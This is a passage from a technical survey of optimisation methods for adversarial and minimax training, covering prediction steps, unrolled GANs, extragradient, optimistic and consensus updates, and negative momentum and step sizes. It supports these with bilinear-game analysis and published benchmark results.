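The determinant is $1-h^2$, compared with 1 for plain alternating steps and $1+h^2$ for simultaneous ones. Substitution shows that each round multiplies $x^2+y^2-2hxy$ by exactly $1-h^2$. At $h=0.1$ this factor is 0.99, so the distance from the saddle point shrinks by about 0.5% per round. A run from $(1,1)$ still circles, but each lap brings it 27% closer to the saddle point, and after 1,000 rounds its distance is about 0.6% of what it was at the start.

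Writing out the step for $y$ shows where the friction comes from:

$$y_{k+1}=y_k+hx_{k+1}+h(x_{k+1}-x_k)=y_k+hx_{k+1}-h^2y_k$$

The first two terms are the plain alternating step. Because the velocity of $x$ is proportional to $-y$, the prediction adds $-h^2y_k$, which pulls $y$ slightly towards zero. In continuous time this gives $\ddot x+h\dot x+x=0$, the equation of a spring with friction proportional to the step size $h$, so the friction vanishes as the steps become small.

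For a matrix game, Yadav and colleagues split the motion into independent oscillators, each with the equation $\ddot z=-\Sigma z-\alpha\Sigma\dot z$, where $\Sigma$ is $\beta/\alpha$ times the square of a singular value of the matrix. The solution shrinks as $e^{-\alpha\Sigma t/2}$, but their printed version mistakenly has $\sqrt\Sigma$ in place of $\Sigma$ in the exponent. The two agree when $\Sigma=1$, but the printed version makes weakly coupled directions appear to settle faster than they do. With both step sizes at 0.1 and a singular value of 0.1, cutting the distance to equilibrium tenfold takes about 46,000 rounds, whereas the printed formula gives 4,600.

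Larger steps help up to a point. Lee, Cho and Yun (2024), in *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization*, analysed a family of methods that includes the prediction step. Each player's gradient uses an extrapolated position of its opponent:

$$\tilde x_{k+1}=x_k+\gamma(x_{k+1}-x_k),\qquad \tilde y_{k+1}=y_k+\delta(y_{k+1}-y_k)$$

Plain alternating steps have $\gamma=\delta=1$, and prediction has $\gamma=2$ and $\delta=1$. With suitable step sizes, such a method provably converges on every bilinear game if and only if $\gamma+\delta>2$. Plain alternating steps just miss this condition, and any net extrapolation is enough to meet it. For prediction, the two players' step sizes $\alpha$ and $\beta$ must satisfy $\alpha\beta<4/(3\sigma_{\max}^2)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the game's matrix.

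Repeating exactly one move is therefore just a convenient choice. If only $x$ is extrapolated and the singular values are 1 and 0.1, the best setting is to extrapolate 100 moves ahead with $\alpha\beta\approx0.02$. This cuts the distance tenfold in about 230 rounds, while prediction at its best step size needs about 340.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Yadav and colleagues also proved a theorem for noisy gradients. It requires a loss that is convex in $u$ and concave in $v$, and learning rates that decay as $C_\alpha/\sqrt k$ and $C_\beta/\sqrt k$. It measures error by the gap

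$$P(u,v)=L(u,v^*)-L(u^*,v)$$

where $(u^*,v^*)$ is a saddle point. For the average iterate after $l$ steps, the expected gap is at most $A/\sqrt l+B\sqrt{l+1}/l$, where

$$A=\frac{D_u^2}{2C_\alpha}+\frac{D_v^2}{2C_\beta},\qquad B=\frac{C_\alpha G_u^2+C_\beta G_v^2}{2}+C_\alpha L_v(G_u^2+D_v^2)$$

The $D$ terms limit each player's distance from the saddle point, the $G$ terms limit the size of the gradients, and $L_v$ limits how fast the gradient in $v$ changes with $u$. The bound shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt l$.

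This result doesn't show that prediction improves on plain descent-ascent. The proof replaces the gradient at the predicted point with the gradient at the current point and counts the difference as an error, which produces the term with $L_v$. Plain simultaneous steps don't have this error, so the same argument gives them a smaller bound. The theorem also assumes that the parameters stay within a fixed distance of the saddle point, which fails when simultaneous steps spiral outwards.

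The gap is a weak measure here. Yadav and colleagues take it to be positive away from a saddle point, but in the game $xy$ both $L(x,0)$ and $L(0,y)$ are zero, so the gap is zero everywhere. The theorem therefore gives no information about the game that motivates the method. The eigenvalues show how the last iterate, which practitioners use, behaves in that game. Lee and colleagues conjectured that their method's last iterate converges for every smooth convex-concave loss, but left the proof to future work.

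### Unrolled GANs

Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016), in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, let the generator anticipate the discriminator. Finding the best possible discriminator before every generator step is too expensive, so unrolling uses one that is a few steps ahead:

1. Start from the current discriminator $\theta_D$ and take $K$ trial steps against the current generator, which gives $\theta_D^K$.
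2. Compute the generator's loss against $\theta_D^K$.
3. Differentiate this loss with respect to the generator's parameters $\theta_G$, including their effect on the trial steps, and update the generator.
4. Discard the trial steps and move the real discriminator one ordinary step from $\theta_D$.

The gradient in step 3 has two terms:

$$\frac{df_K}{d\theta_G}=\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_G}+\frac{\partial f(\theta_G,\theta_D^K)}{\partial\theta_D^K}\,\frac{d\theta_D^K}{d\theta_G}$$

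In unrolling, the first term of the generator's gradient treats the future discriminator as fixed, and the second accounts for how that discriminator would change if the generator moved. The second term discourages mode collapse, because the discriminator would lower the score wherever the samples gathered. If the number of unrolled steps $K$ is large enough for the discriminator to reach its optimum, the second term vanishes, since small changes in the discriminator no longer affect the loss.

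Unrolling differs from training the discriminator several times per generator step. Repeated training keeps the discriminator's extra updates, and its generator gradient ignores how those updates depend on the generator.

In the bilinear game, $K$ trial steps of size $h$ take $y$ to $y+Khx$. The generator's loss becomes $xy+Khx^2$, which curves upwards in $x$, and this curvature acts as friction. It adds $2Khx$ to the slope, half from each term of the gradient, so a version without the second term has half the friction. The table compares the methods for alternating steps with $h=0.1$ and the generator moving first.

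| Method | Determinant | Rounds to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain alternating steps | 1 | never |
| Prediction | 0.99 | 458 |
| Unrolling, $K=1$, first term only | 0.99 | 458 |
| Unrolling, $K=1$, both terms | 0.98 | 228 |
| Unrolling, $K=5$, first term only | 0.95 | 90 |
| Unrolling, $K=5$, both terms | 0.90 | 44 |

Looking one step ahead gives the same damping whichever player does it. More trial steps increase the damping, but the computation grows linearly with the number of steps, $K$.

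### How much variety unrolling restores

Metz and colleagues tested unrolling mainly as a remedy for mode collapse. On data with eight clusters arranged in a circle, a standard GAN moved from cluster to cluster, while one with 10 unrolling steps settled on all eight. A recurrent generator that drew handwritten digits column by column also cycled through blob-like shapes when trained without unrolling, but with 20 steps it appeared to cover the whole dataset.

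They also introduced the test with 1,000 kinds of stacked digits that Huang and colleagues later used for R3GAN. Networks of reasonable size covered all 1,000 kinds without unrolling, so Metz and colleagues shrank them until the standard GAN failed. The table gives the average number of kinds covered, with standard errors.

| Discriminator size | No unrolling | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
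| Quarter | 31 ± 21 | 65 ± 35 | 236 ± 63 | 327 ± 75 |
| Half | 628 ± 141 | 524 ± 56 | 732 ± 45 | 817 ± 38 |

Unrolling five or ten steps helped at both sizes, and relatively more with the weaker discriminator. Unrolling a single step didn't reliably help. In a related test with coloured digits, it made the range of colours less accurate than no unrolling did, at all three network sizes. Metz and colleagues suspected that the single step introduced oscillations.

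On CIFAR-10, the images looked about equally good with and without unrolling. The test of variety was a search for the noise vector that best reproduced each of a sample of training images. The average squared error fell from 0.0231 without unrolling to 0.0181 with 10 steps, and the 10-step GANs gave the best match for 61% of the images.

Results from other groups vary widely with the setup. *VEEGAN* (2017) reports 48.7 kinds of stacked digits for an unrolled GAN and 99 for an ordinary DCGAN. *PacGAN* (2017) repeats the 48.7 figure but adds that 10 unrolling steps can recover up to 82% of the kinds. *Mode matching in GANs through latent space learning and inversion* (2018) lists 842, taken from an earlier paper. In *Multi-Agent Diverse Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017), an unrolled GAN found all 1,000 kinds when the three digits were placed in different parts of one image instead of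 in its colour channels. These counts mostly reflect the networks and settings, so one such table is a poor basis for ranking methods.

### Twenty-five settings on CIFAR-10

Yadav and colleagues compared prediction with unrolling in 2017. They trained DCGAN for 100 passes through CIFAR-10 at five learning rates, from 0.0002 (the usual rate) to 0.001, with five random starts at each.

| Method | Collapsed, out of 25 | Seconds per pass |
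|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | 20 | 35 |
| Unrolled GAN, 5 steps | 14 | 139 |
| DCGAN with prediction | 1 | 38 |

The gap between 20 collapses and one is too large to be chance, and prediction added only about 9% to the training time. But four of the five learning rates were higher than DCGAN's default, so 20 in 25 runs isn't DCGAN's usual failure rate. Raising Adam's momentum setting from 0.5 to 0.9 at the default learning rate made all three methods stable, although plain DCGAN then produced worse images than the other two.

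The comparison is less informative about unrolling because Yadav and colleagues blocked differentiation through the trial steps, which removes the second term of the gradient. They report that the full version collapsed on this architecture, as did versions with fewer steps. Metz and colleagues had trained the full version on CIFAR-10 with a different network and a generator learning rate of 0.0001. In their ablation on the eight clusters, the second term made no difference while the discriminator stayed close to its optimum. When the generator took five steps for each discriminator step, training needed 5 unrolling steps with the second term and 10 without it.

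The bilinear game doesn't explain the result either. In that game, five unrolling steps damp the motion about five times as fast as prediction, even without the second term. Either the collapses on CIFAR-10 had a cause other than undamped circling, or the linear analysis is too crude for DCGAN trained with Adam.

### Higher learning rates, similar images

In a second 2017 experiment, Yadav and colleagues trained Stacked GAN, a stronger model with more than one generator, on CIFAR-10 and applied prediction to the generators. The table gives inception scores, a measure of image quality.

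| Learning rate | Passes through the data | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 200 | 8.44 | 8.55 |
| 0.0005 | 200 | 7.90 | 8.13 |
| 0.001 | 200 | 1.52 | 7.96 |
| 0.0005 | 40 | 5.80 | 8.10 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 1.42 | 7.79 |

At the lowest learning rate, the gain from prediction is 0.11, no larger than the reported spread of either score. At the highest, the run collapses without prediction but is usable with it. This agrees with the derivation, in which friction grows with the step size, though a low learning rate also leaves less instability to correct. The best score with prediction still came from the lowest rate, but prediction made training faster. At a rate of 0.0005, the score with prediction after 40 passes was within 0.03 points of its score after 200.

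On their University of Maryland project page, Yadav and colleagues report training DCGAN at ten times its standard learning rate. They found that prediction had a strong stabilising effect for images of 64 by 64 pixels or more and a mild one for smaller images. Averaged over five runs, prediction also sped up the training of a class-conditional GAN on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels.

### Domain adaptation and fair classification

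Yadav and colleagues also tested prediction with an adversary that looks for unwanted information in a classifier's features. In a toy problem, a network had to tell odd digits from even ones. They added noise to 70% of the odd digits and 30% of the even ones, so the noise gave a clue to the answer, and used an adversary to penalise features that revealed the noise. At a learning rate of 0.0001, prediction made almost no difference. At 0.001, training collapsed early without prediction but stayed stable with it, under both plain gradient steps and Adam.

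The results on real domain adaptation were mixed. The Office dataset contains Amazon product pictures, webcam pictures and digital SLR photographs of 31 kinds of object. In each task, a domain-adversarial network had to adapt from one of these sources to another.

| Task | Accuracy without prediction (%) | With prediction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon to webcam | 73.4 | 74.7 |
| Webcam to Amazon | 51.6 | 58.5 |
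| SLR to Amazon | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| Amazon to SLR | 76.5 | 73.5 |

Between webcam and SLR pictures, which look much alike, accuracy was already above 95%. With prediction, it rose by 0.6 points in one direction and fell by 0.4 in the other. Yadav and colleagues concluded that prediction helps when the two sources differ noticeably, citing three gains of 1.3 to 6.9 points. But accuracy fell by 3 points in one direction between Amazon and SLR pictures, which differ just as much in either direction. Without repeated runs, the two large gains are suggestive and the smaller changes could be noise.

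For fair classification, they used the Adult census data, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained 100 randomly chosen networks with and without prediction. For a range of weights $t$, they then selected the network with the highest accuracy minus $t$ times discrimination on validation data, where discrimination is the gap between men and women in the average prediction. The networks selected with prediction had stronger encoders and did better on test data, averaged over five random splits. Because the experiment compares only the best networks from a search, it shows that prediction gave the search better candidates but doesn't show that it made a typical network fairer.

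### Later tests of looking ahead

In *Interaction Matters*, Liang and Stokes (2018) studied a modified version in which both players step from their current point but use the gradients at a jointly predicted one, much like the older extragradient method. They proved that its last iterate converges exponentially fast on bilinear games. They then compared several stabilised update rules on small Wasserstein GANs with a gradient penalty, using 16 random starts. Consensus optimisation, a rival method, performed best at learning the covariance of a normal distribution but had no lead on a ring of eight clusters. All the stabilised rules converge on the bilinear game, so that test didn't settle which would work best on even a small GAN.

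Lee and colleagues came closer to repeating the original method on images. In 2024 they trained WGAN-GP with Adam and updated the discriminator against an extrapolated generator. On bedroom photographs, they used $\delta=2$ for the generator, which is equivalent to Yadav and colleagues' prediction step. The best settings on the other datasets were $\delta=4$ (three moves ahead) for handwritten digits and $\delta=1.2$ (a fifth of a move ahead) for CIFAR-10. The table gives FID with standard deviations.

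| Updates | Digits | CIFAR-10 | Bedrooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | 3.97 ± 1.3 | 45.0 ± 1.2 | 131.2 ± 8.4 |
| Alternating | 1.85 ± 0.3 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 9.0 ± 1.2 |
| Alternating with extrapolation | 1.53 ± 0.3 | 23.8 ± 1.5 | 6.3 ± 0.6 |

Extrapolation clearly helped on bedrooms and made no measurable difference on CIFAR-10. On the digits, Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rates for their own method and reused them for the others, which may account for the small gain. Switching from simultaneous to alternating updates mattered far more on every dataset. The comparison measured image quality in GANs with a gradient penalty and tuned learning rates, so it doesn't test whether prediction would again prevent nearly all collapses in a GAN with no penalty and high learning rates.

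## Extragradient, optimistic steps and unusual step sizes

Prediction and unrolling usually let only one player look ahead. Other update rules let both players look ahead, reuse old gradients, add a term that favours small gradients, or change the size and sign of the steps. Most of these rules converge when applied to the bilinear game, but two popular ones, extra discriminator steps and unequal learning rates, do not.

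### Extragradient

The extragradient method dates from 1976, long before GANs. Both players take a trial step and compute their gradients at the point it reaches. They then go back to where they started and take the real step with those gradients:

$$\begin{aligned}\tilde x&=x_k-h\nabla_xL(x_k,y_k),&\tilde y&=y_k+h\nabla_yL(x_k,y_k)\\ x_{k+1}&=x_k-h\nabla_xL(\tilde x,\tilde y),&y_{k+1}&=y_k+h\nabla_yL(\tilde x,\tilde y)\end{aligned}$$

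On the bilinear game $xy$, the trial point is $(x_k-hy_k,\;y_k+hx_k)$, so the real step is

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-hy_k-h^2x_k,\qquad y_{k+1}=y_k+hx_k-h^2y_k$$

The last term in each formula pulls that player's value towards zero. Squaring the two formulas and adding them shows that each update multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by $(1-h^2)^2+h^2=1-h^2+h^4$. At $h=0.1$ this is 0.9901, so the distance shrinks by about 0.5% per update, whereas a plain simultaneous step increases it by 0.5%. The method converges on this game at any step size below 1. It converges fastest at about 0.71, where 16 updates cut the distance tenfold.

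Gidel and colleagues explain the trial step as an approximation to the *implicit method*, in which each player uses the gradient at the point where its step will end. On $xy$, reversing an implicit step is the same as taking a simultaneous step in the opposite direction, which multiplies the squared distance by $1+h^2$. The implicit step therefore divides the squared distance by $1+h^2$ and converges at any step size. Finding the end point in advance is generally impractical for a neural network, so extragradient uses the trial step to estimate it. The estimate is good because extragradient multiplies the squared distance by $1-h^2+h^4$, which differs from the implicit method's $1/(1+h^2)$ only by terms of order $h^6$.

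With exact gradients and a suitable step size, extragradient converges for every smooth convex-concave loss that has a saddle point. The last iterate itself converges, so the iterates don't need to be averaged.

### Optimistic steps

Extragradient computes two gradients per update. Optimistic descent-ascent needs only one, because it reuses the gradient from the previous step:

$$\begin{aligned}x_{k+1}&=x_k-2h\nabla_xL(x_k,y_k)+h\nabla_xL(x_{k-1},y_{k-1})\\ y_{k+1}&=y_k+2h\nabla_yL(x_k,y_k)-h\nabla_yL(x_{k-1},y_{k-1})\end{aligned}$$

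Each player guesses its next gradient by adding the change since the previous step to its current gradient, then moves along that guess. Gidel and colleagues derived the same rule from extragradient by reusing the gradient from the previous trial point for each trial step, a method they call *extrapolation from the past*.

A calculation by Liang and Stokes gives the long-run effect on the bilinear game. Each update multiplies the squared distance by

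$$\frac{1+\sqrt{1-4h^2}}{2}$$

for $h$ up to 0.5. At $h=0.1$ this is 0.9899, slightly better than extragradient at half the cost. The largest workable step size is lower, at about 0.58.

Optimistic steps also help when the loss has weak curvature. Gidel and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex-concave loss, each update with step size $1/(4\ell)$ multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most $1-\mu/(4\ell)$. For the loss $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}x^2+xy-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}y^2$ with $\varepsilon=0.01$, this guarantees a tenfold reduction in distance within about 1,840 updates. Simultaneous steps need about 46,000 updates at their best step size.

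### Looking ahead with Adam

In 2018 Gidel and colleagues combined these ideas with Adam and trained two Wasserstein GANs on CIFAR-10, a DCGAN with weight clipping and a residual network with a gradient penalty. After an extensive search for good Adam settings, they ran each method for 500,000 generator updates from five random starts. The table gives the best inception scores. "Averaged" means the weights were averaged uniformly over training.

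| Update rule | Weight clipping | Gradient penalty | Gradient penalty, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, simultaneous | 6.05 ± 0.12 | 7.51 ± 0.17 | 7.68 ± 0.43 |
| Adam, five discriminator steps | 5.45 ± 0.08 | 7.57 ± 0.02 | 8.01 ± 0.05 |
| Adam with extragradient | 6.38 ± 0.09 | 7.90 ± 0.11 | 8.47 ± 0.10 |
| Adam with extrapolation from the past | 5.98 ± 0.15 | 7.84 ± 0.06 | 8.01 ± 0.09 |
| Optimistic Adam | 5.74 ± 0.10 | 7.98 ± 0.08 | 8.18 ± 0.09 |

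The last two methods both take optimistic steps but update Adam's running averages differently. Extragradient improved both GANs. The two methods that need less computation improved only the GAN with a gradient penalty, although they should do as well as extragradient on the bilinear game. Gidel and colleagues do not prove that any of the Adam versions converge.

These are the best scores from each run, so they measure image quality and not whether training stayed stable. Extragradient also used twice as many gradients per update as simultaneous Adam. Its uniform average scored higher than an exponential moving average (8.47 against 8.13). Yazıcı and colleagues found the reverse on the same dataset, so which average works better seems to depend on the GAN and how it is trained.

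### Minibatch noise can undo extragradient

These convergence results assume exact gradients, but GANs estimate their gradients from small random batches. In ordinary minimisation of a single loss, a noisy gradient step still tends to move the parameters closer to the minimum until they are very near it. In a game, the exact gradient is at right angles to the direction of the equilibrium, so a small error can point the step away from it.

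Chavdarova, Fleuret and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Noise in GAN Training with Variance Reduced Extragradient*, constructed a game in which minibatch noise makes extragradient diverge. In its simplest form, the game has $n$ separate copies of $xy$, one per training example, and each example provides gradients only for its own copy. Each update draws one batch for the trial step and another for the real step, each containing a fraction $p$ of the examples.

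A copy moves only if its example is in the second batch. If the example was also in the first, the copy makes a full extragradient step, and its squared distance changes by the factor $1-h^2+h^4$. If it wasn't, the trial step left the copy where it was. The real step is then a plain simultaneous step, and the squared distance grows by the factor $1+h^2$. On average, the factor is

$$1+p\big[(1-p)h^2-p(h^2-h^4)\big]$$

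This is above 1 whenever a batch contains half the dataset or less. With $h=0.1$ and a tenth of the data in each batch, the expected squared distance grows by 0.08% per update, but with exact gradients it shrinks by 1%. In this game, using the same batch for both steps would restore convergence, because every copy that moved would make a full extragradient step. That fix requires that each example has its own parameters and that all examples share the same equilibrium, which isn't true of a GAN.

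An older theorem seems to contradict this result. It states that if the players stay within a bounded region and the noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, the average of extragradient's trial points after $T$ updates has an expected error of at most

$$\frac{R^2}{hT}+\frac72h\sigma^2$$

where $R$ is the width of the region. In Chavdarova and colleagues' game, the players can move without limit and the noise grows with their distance from the equilibrium, so the theorem doesn't apply. If the game confined the players to a bounded region, the average iterate would converge, but the theorem still wouldn't cover the last iterate.

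### Reducing the noise

Chavdarova and colleagues combined extragradient with *variance reduction*. Their method occasionally saves a snapshot $\omega_S$ of both players' parameters and computes the gradient there on the whole dataset. Between snapshots, it corrects the gradient for each example $i$:

$$\nabla L_i(\omega)-\nabla L_i(\omega_S)+\nabla L(\omega_S)$$

While the parameters $\omega$ remain close to the snapshot, the first two terms nearly cancel, which removes much of the noise. One pass through the data takes about five times as much computation as with plain stochastic gradients. In a version of the noisy game with 100 examples, only this method and its variants converged, among those tested.

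They then trained deep residual GANs on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photos. Extragradient with Adam collapsed in every run. The variance-reduced version never collapsed, although it took longer to converge. The table gives the best FID of each method.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, alternating | 21.70 | 5.66 |
| Adam with extragradient | 18.65 | 5.14 |
| Variance-reduced extragradient | 23.56 | 4.81 |
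| Variance-reduced, from the best extragradient checkpoint | 16.77 | 4.88 |

For the result in the last row, Chavdarova and colleagues took the best checkpoint of a run that later diverged and continued training from it with the variance-reduced method. Training stayed stable and the images improved. Brock and colleagues had failed to save BigGAN by going back to an earlier checkpoint and changing its settings, but they hadn't tried this kind of update rule.

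The comparison doesn't prove that noise caused the collapses, because the variance-reduced method also replaced Adam with a constant step size. BigGAN gives mixed evidence about noise. Chavdarova and colleagues point out that an eightfold larger batch, which has less noise, improved BigGAN's inception score by 46%. But its runs with the largest batches collapsed, while those with smaller batches lasted a million steps.

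### Consensus optimisation

Extragradient's friction depends on the step size and disappears as the steps become small. Consensus optimisation, which Mescheder and colleagues proposed in 2017, provides friction that remains even in continuous time. If $v$ is the gradient vector field, the players follow the modified field

$$w=v-\gamma\,\nabla\tfrac12\|v\|^2$$

The added term moves both players towards points where their gradients are small. On this part of the update they cooperate, hence the name.

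On the bilinear game, $\tfrac12\|v\|^2=\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, so the added term points directly towards the saddle point. A simultaneous step multiplies the squared distance by $(1-h\gamma)^2+h^2$. With $h=0.1$ and $\gamma=1$, this factor is 0.82, which is much stronger damping than extragradient provides. Setting $\gamma=h$ gives exactly extragradient's factor, so on this game extragradient is consensus optimisation with a small $\gamma$.

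The damping works in more general games too. The added term equals $-\gamma J^\top v$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of $v$, so near an equilibrium the Jacobian of the modified field is $J-\gamma J^\top J$. For an eigenvector $z$ of length 1, the real part of the eigenvalue is

$$\mathrm{Re}(\bar z^\top Jz)-\gamma\|Jz\|^2$$

At a saddle point the first term is never positive, and the second is negative unless $Jz=0$. Fast rotation makes $\|Jz\|$ large, so the fastest rotation receives the most damping. In the Dirac-GAN, both eigenvalues have real part $-\gamma f'(0)^2$.

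In their 2017 tests on a convolutional GAN, Mescheder and colleagues found that the losses fluctuated strongly with alternating steps but stayed almost constant with consensus optimisation. Consensus optimisation gave only slightly better final results, although its advantage grew with four convolutional layers instead of three. The method needs second derivatives of the loss, as a gradient penalty does.

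Its weakness is that a small gradient doesn't always indicate a solution. Consider

$$f(x,y)=-\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{y^2}{2}$$

with $x$ minimising and $y$ maximising. At the origin both players are at their worst possible settings, and ordinary gradient steps move away from it. But the modified field is $(1-\gamma)(x,y)$, which draws both players to the origin if $\gamma$ is above 1. If the two curvatures were $a$ instead of 1, this would happen for $\gamma$ above $1/a$, so sharply curved bad points are the easiest to make attractive. Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that consensus optimisation can create such false points of attraction. A smaller $\gamma$ reduces the risk but also weakens the damping.

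### Negative momentum

Momentum adds a fraction $\beta$ of a player's previous move to its next one:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k-h\nabla_xL+\beta(x_k-x_{k-1})$$

In ordinary training the momentum coefficient $\beta$ is positive, which speeds up movement in a consistent direction. *Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* (2018) proposes a negative $\beta$, so that each step partly reverses the previous one. The paper compares simultaneous and alternating steps with different values of $\beta$ and proves that, of these combinations, only alternating steps with negative momentum converge on the bilinear game.

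An eigenvalue calculation shows the effect of the sign. For small $h$, an alternating update multiplies the squared distance by about

$$1+\frac{2\beta h^2}{(1-\beta)^3}$$

At $\beta=0$ the factor is 1, so the path is the closed orbit of plain alternating steps. Positive momentum makes the path spiral outwards, by several per cent per update at $\beta=0.5$ and $h=0.1$. Negative momentum makes it spiral inwards, most strongly at $\beta=-\tfrac12$, where the factor is 0.997 for $h=0.1$. Extragradient and optimistic steps provide stronger damping.

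*Negative Momentum for Improved Game Dynamics* also reports benefits on real datasets with the original, saturating generator loss. But when Yadav and colleagues raised Adam's momentum setting from 0.5 to 0.9, their DCGAN became more stable, the opposite of what the bilinear game predicts.

*On the Suboptimality of Negative Momentum for Minimax Optimization* (Zhang, 2020) extended the theory of negative momentum to strongly convex-concave losses, where it speeds up local convergence but does not reach the best possible rate. Shugart and Altschuler list negative momentum as needing on the order of $\kappa^{1.5}$ iterations, the same as plain alternating steps, while extragradient and optimistic steps need on the order of $\kappa$.

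### Extra discriminator steps and unequal learning rates

In many GANs, the discriminator takes several steps for each generator step. On the bilinear game, this only makes the orbit behave as if the step size were larger. Heusel and colleagues (2017) proposed a related change, the *two time-scale update rule*, which gives the generator and discriminator different learning rates.

On the bilinear game, simultaneous steps with rates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ still spiral outwards, and the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of $1+\alpha\beta$ per step on average. Raising the discriminator's rate from 0.1 to 0.4 while keeping the generator's at 0.1 increases this growth from 1% to 4% per step.

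Unequal learning rates don't help on the Dirac-GAN either. In continuous time, with the classic or Wasserstein loss, they only stretch the circular training path into an ellipse.

Training the discriminator faster can still help when the generator's loss curves downward along some direction in the generator's own parameters, as Fiez and Ratliff's theorem describes. Gidel and colleagues found that tuning the two learning rates separately was important on CIFAR-10.

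The evidence for extra discriminator steps is mixed. In Gidel and colleagues' experiments, taking five per generator step lowered the clipped GAN's score from 6.05 to 5.45 and, without averaging, made little difference to the penalised GAN. Chavdarova and colleagues needed the same ratio to stabilise their Adam baselines on deep networks, but their variance-reduced method worked with one discriminator step per generator step.

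### Negative step sizes

In 2025, Shugart and Altschuler constructed step-size schedules that make plain descent-ascent converge on the bilinear game. These schedules rely on negative step sizes, with which the minimising player briefly raises the loss or the maximising player briefly lowers it.

Their simplest schedule has two steps. In the first, $x$ uses step size $h$ and $y$ uses $-h$. In the second, the signs are reversed. On the bilinear game, the two steps together multiply the parameters by

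$$\begin{pmatrix}1&h\\h&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-h\\-h&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1-h^2&0\\0&1-h^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal terms, which cause the rotation, cancel. Each pair of steps therefore moves the players straight towards the saddle point and multiplies their distance from it by $1-h^2$, or 0.99 at $h=0.1$. From $(1,-1)$, for example, the first step moves the players outwards to $(1.1,-1.1)$ and the second brings them back to $(0.99,-0.99)$.

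Shugart and Altschuler compare this to parallel parking, in which a car moves forwards and backwards at different angles and ends up farther to the side. For a general loss, the two steps cancel to first order and leave a small movement of about

$$-h^2\,\nabla^2f\,\nabla f$$

where $\nabla f$ is the ordinary gradient of the loss in all the parameters. This is a gradient step on $\tfrac12\|\nabla f\|^2$, the same pull towards small gradients as in consensus optimisation. The schedule obtains it without computing second derivatives.

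In a matrix game, varying $h$ from pair to pair makes convergence much faster. If the singular values lie between 0.1 and 1, cutting the distance tenfold takes about 230 steps with the best constant $h$, 30 steps with the best varying schedule, and about 340 rounds with the prediction method. Shugart and Altschuler prove that no method using only gradients has a better worst-case rate on such games than the varying schedule. But the schedule requires some very large steps. In this example the sizes range from about 1 to 9, and a single step can multiply the distance by ten before the other step in its pair reverses the increase.

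The table compares the update rules on the bilinear game at $h=0.1$. One gradient means the gradients of both players.

| Update rule | Change in squared distance | Gradients to cut the distance tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous steps | × 1.01 per step | never |
| Negative momentum, $\beta=-\tfrac12$, alternating | × 0.997 per step | about 1,550 |
| Extragradient | × 0.990 per update | about 930 |
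| Negative step sizes | × 0.980 per pair | about 460 |
| Optimistic steps | × 0.990 per step | about 450 |
| Consensus optimisation, $\gamma=1$ | × 0.82 per step | 23, plus second derivatives |

### What negative step sizes can guarantee

The two-step schedule can fail when gradients don't change in proportion to the parameters. If a loss has the same slope at both points, the forward and backward steps cancel, so the players make no progress. For such losses, Shugart and Altschuler use a schedule with a net forward movement. They flip a coin before each pair of steps. On heads, $x$ steps forwards and $y$ backwards, and then only $y$ steps forwards. On tails, the players swap roles.

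On average, the pair makes half an ordinary descent-ascent step plus a move towards smaller gradients, which is approximately one step of consensus optimisation. On the bilinear game at $h=0.1$, it reduces the expected squared distance by about 0.5%, compared with 2% for the first schedule.

For any smooth convex-concave loss with a saddle point, they prove that after $T$ pairs,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(z_{2t})\|^2\le\frac{2\,\|z_0-z^*\|^2}{h^2(1-3\ell h)\,T}$$

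where $z$ stands for both players' parameters, $z^*$ is a saddle point and $h$ is below $1/(3\ell)$. The gradient therefore becomes small at the best iterate but not necessarily at the last one. If the loss is strongly convex-concave, the last iterate does converge, and the number of steps is of order $\kappa$, compared with $\kappa^2$ for simultaneous steps.

They tested the method numerically only on bilinear games, not on neural networks. For non-convex losses, the link to consensus optimisation gives local convergence with arbitrarily small step sizes, but they leave the convergence rate as an open question, along with the effect of noisy gradients. They expect the schedule to be sensitive to rounding and gradient errors because it depends on large movements cancelling, so noise could be a more serious problem here than for extragradient.

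### Stable points that are not solutions

Better damping makes more points stable, and some of them may be bad solutions. Daskalakis and Panageas (2018), in *The Limit Points of (Optimistic) Gradient Descent in Min-Max Optimization*, examined where plain and optimistic steps can settle. By a local solution they mean a local Nash equilibrium. For sufficiently small step sizes, they prove that

$$\text{local solutions}\;\subset\;\text{stable for plain steps}\;\subset\;\text{stable for optimistic steps}$$

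The first inclusion requires every eigenvalue of the gradient field's Jacobian to have a nonzero real part, which excludes the bilinear game. Both inclusions can be strict. Almost no starting points lead to an unstable point, although for optimistic steps the proof needs an extra condition on the second derivatives.

Their example of a point that is stable for plain steps but isn't a local solution is the origin of

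$$f(x,y)=-\frac{x^2}{8}-\frac{y^2}{2}+\frac{6}{10}xy$$

The eigenvalues at the origin are −0.2 and −0.55, so plain descent-ascent converges there with small steps, although $x$ could lower its loss by moving if $y$ stayed still. The origin isn't necessarily a bad outcome, because it is a local minimax point in Jin and colleagues' sense. If $y$ responds optimally, with $y=0.6x$, the loss becomes $0.055x^2$, which has its minimum at the origin.

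The extra points that optimistic steps make stable can be worse. One example is the origin of

$$f(x,y)=\frac{x^2}{2}+\frac{y^2}{2}+4xy$$

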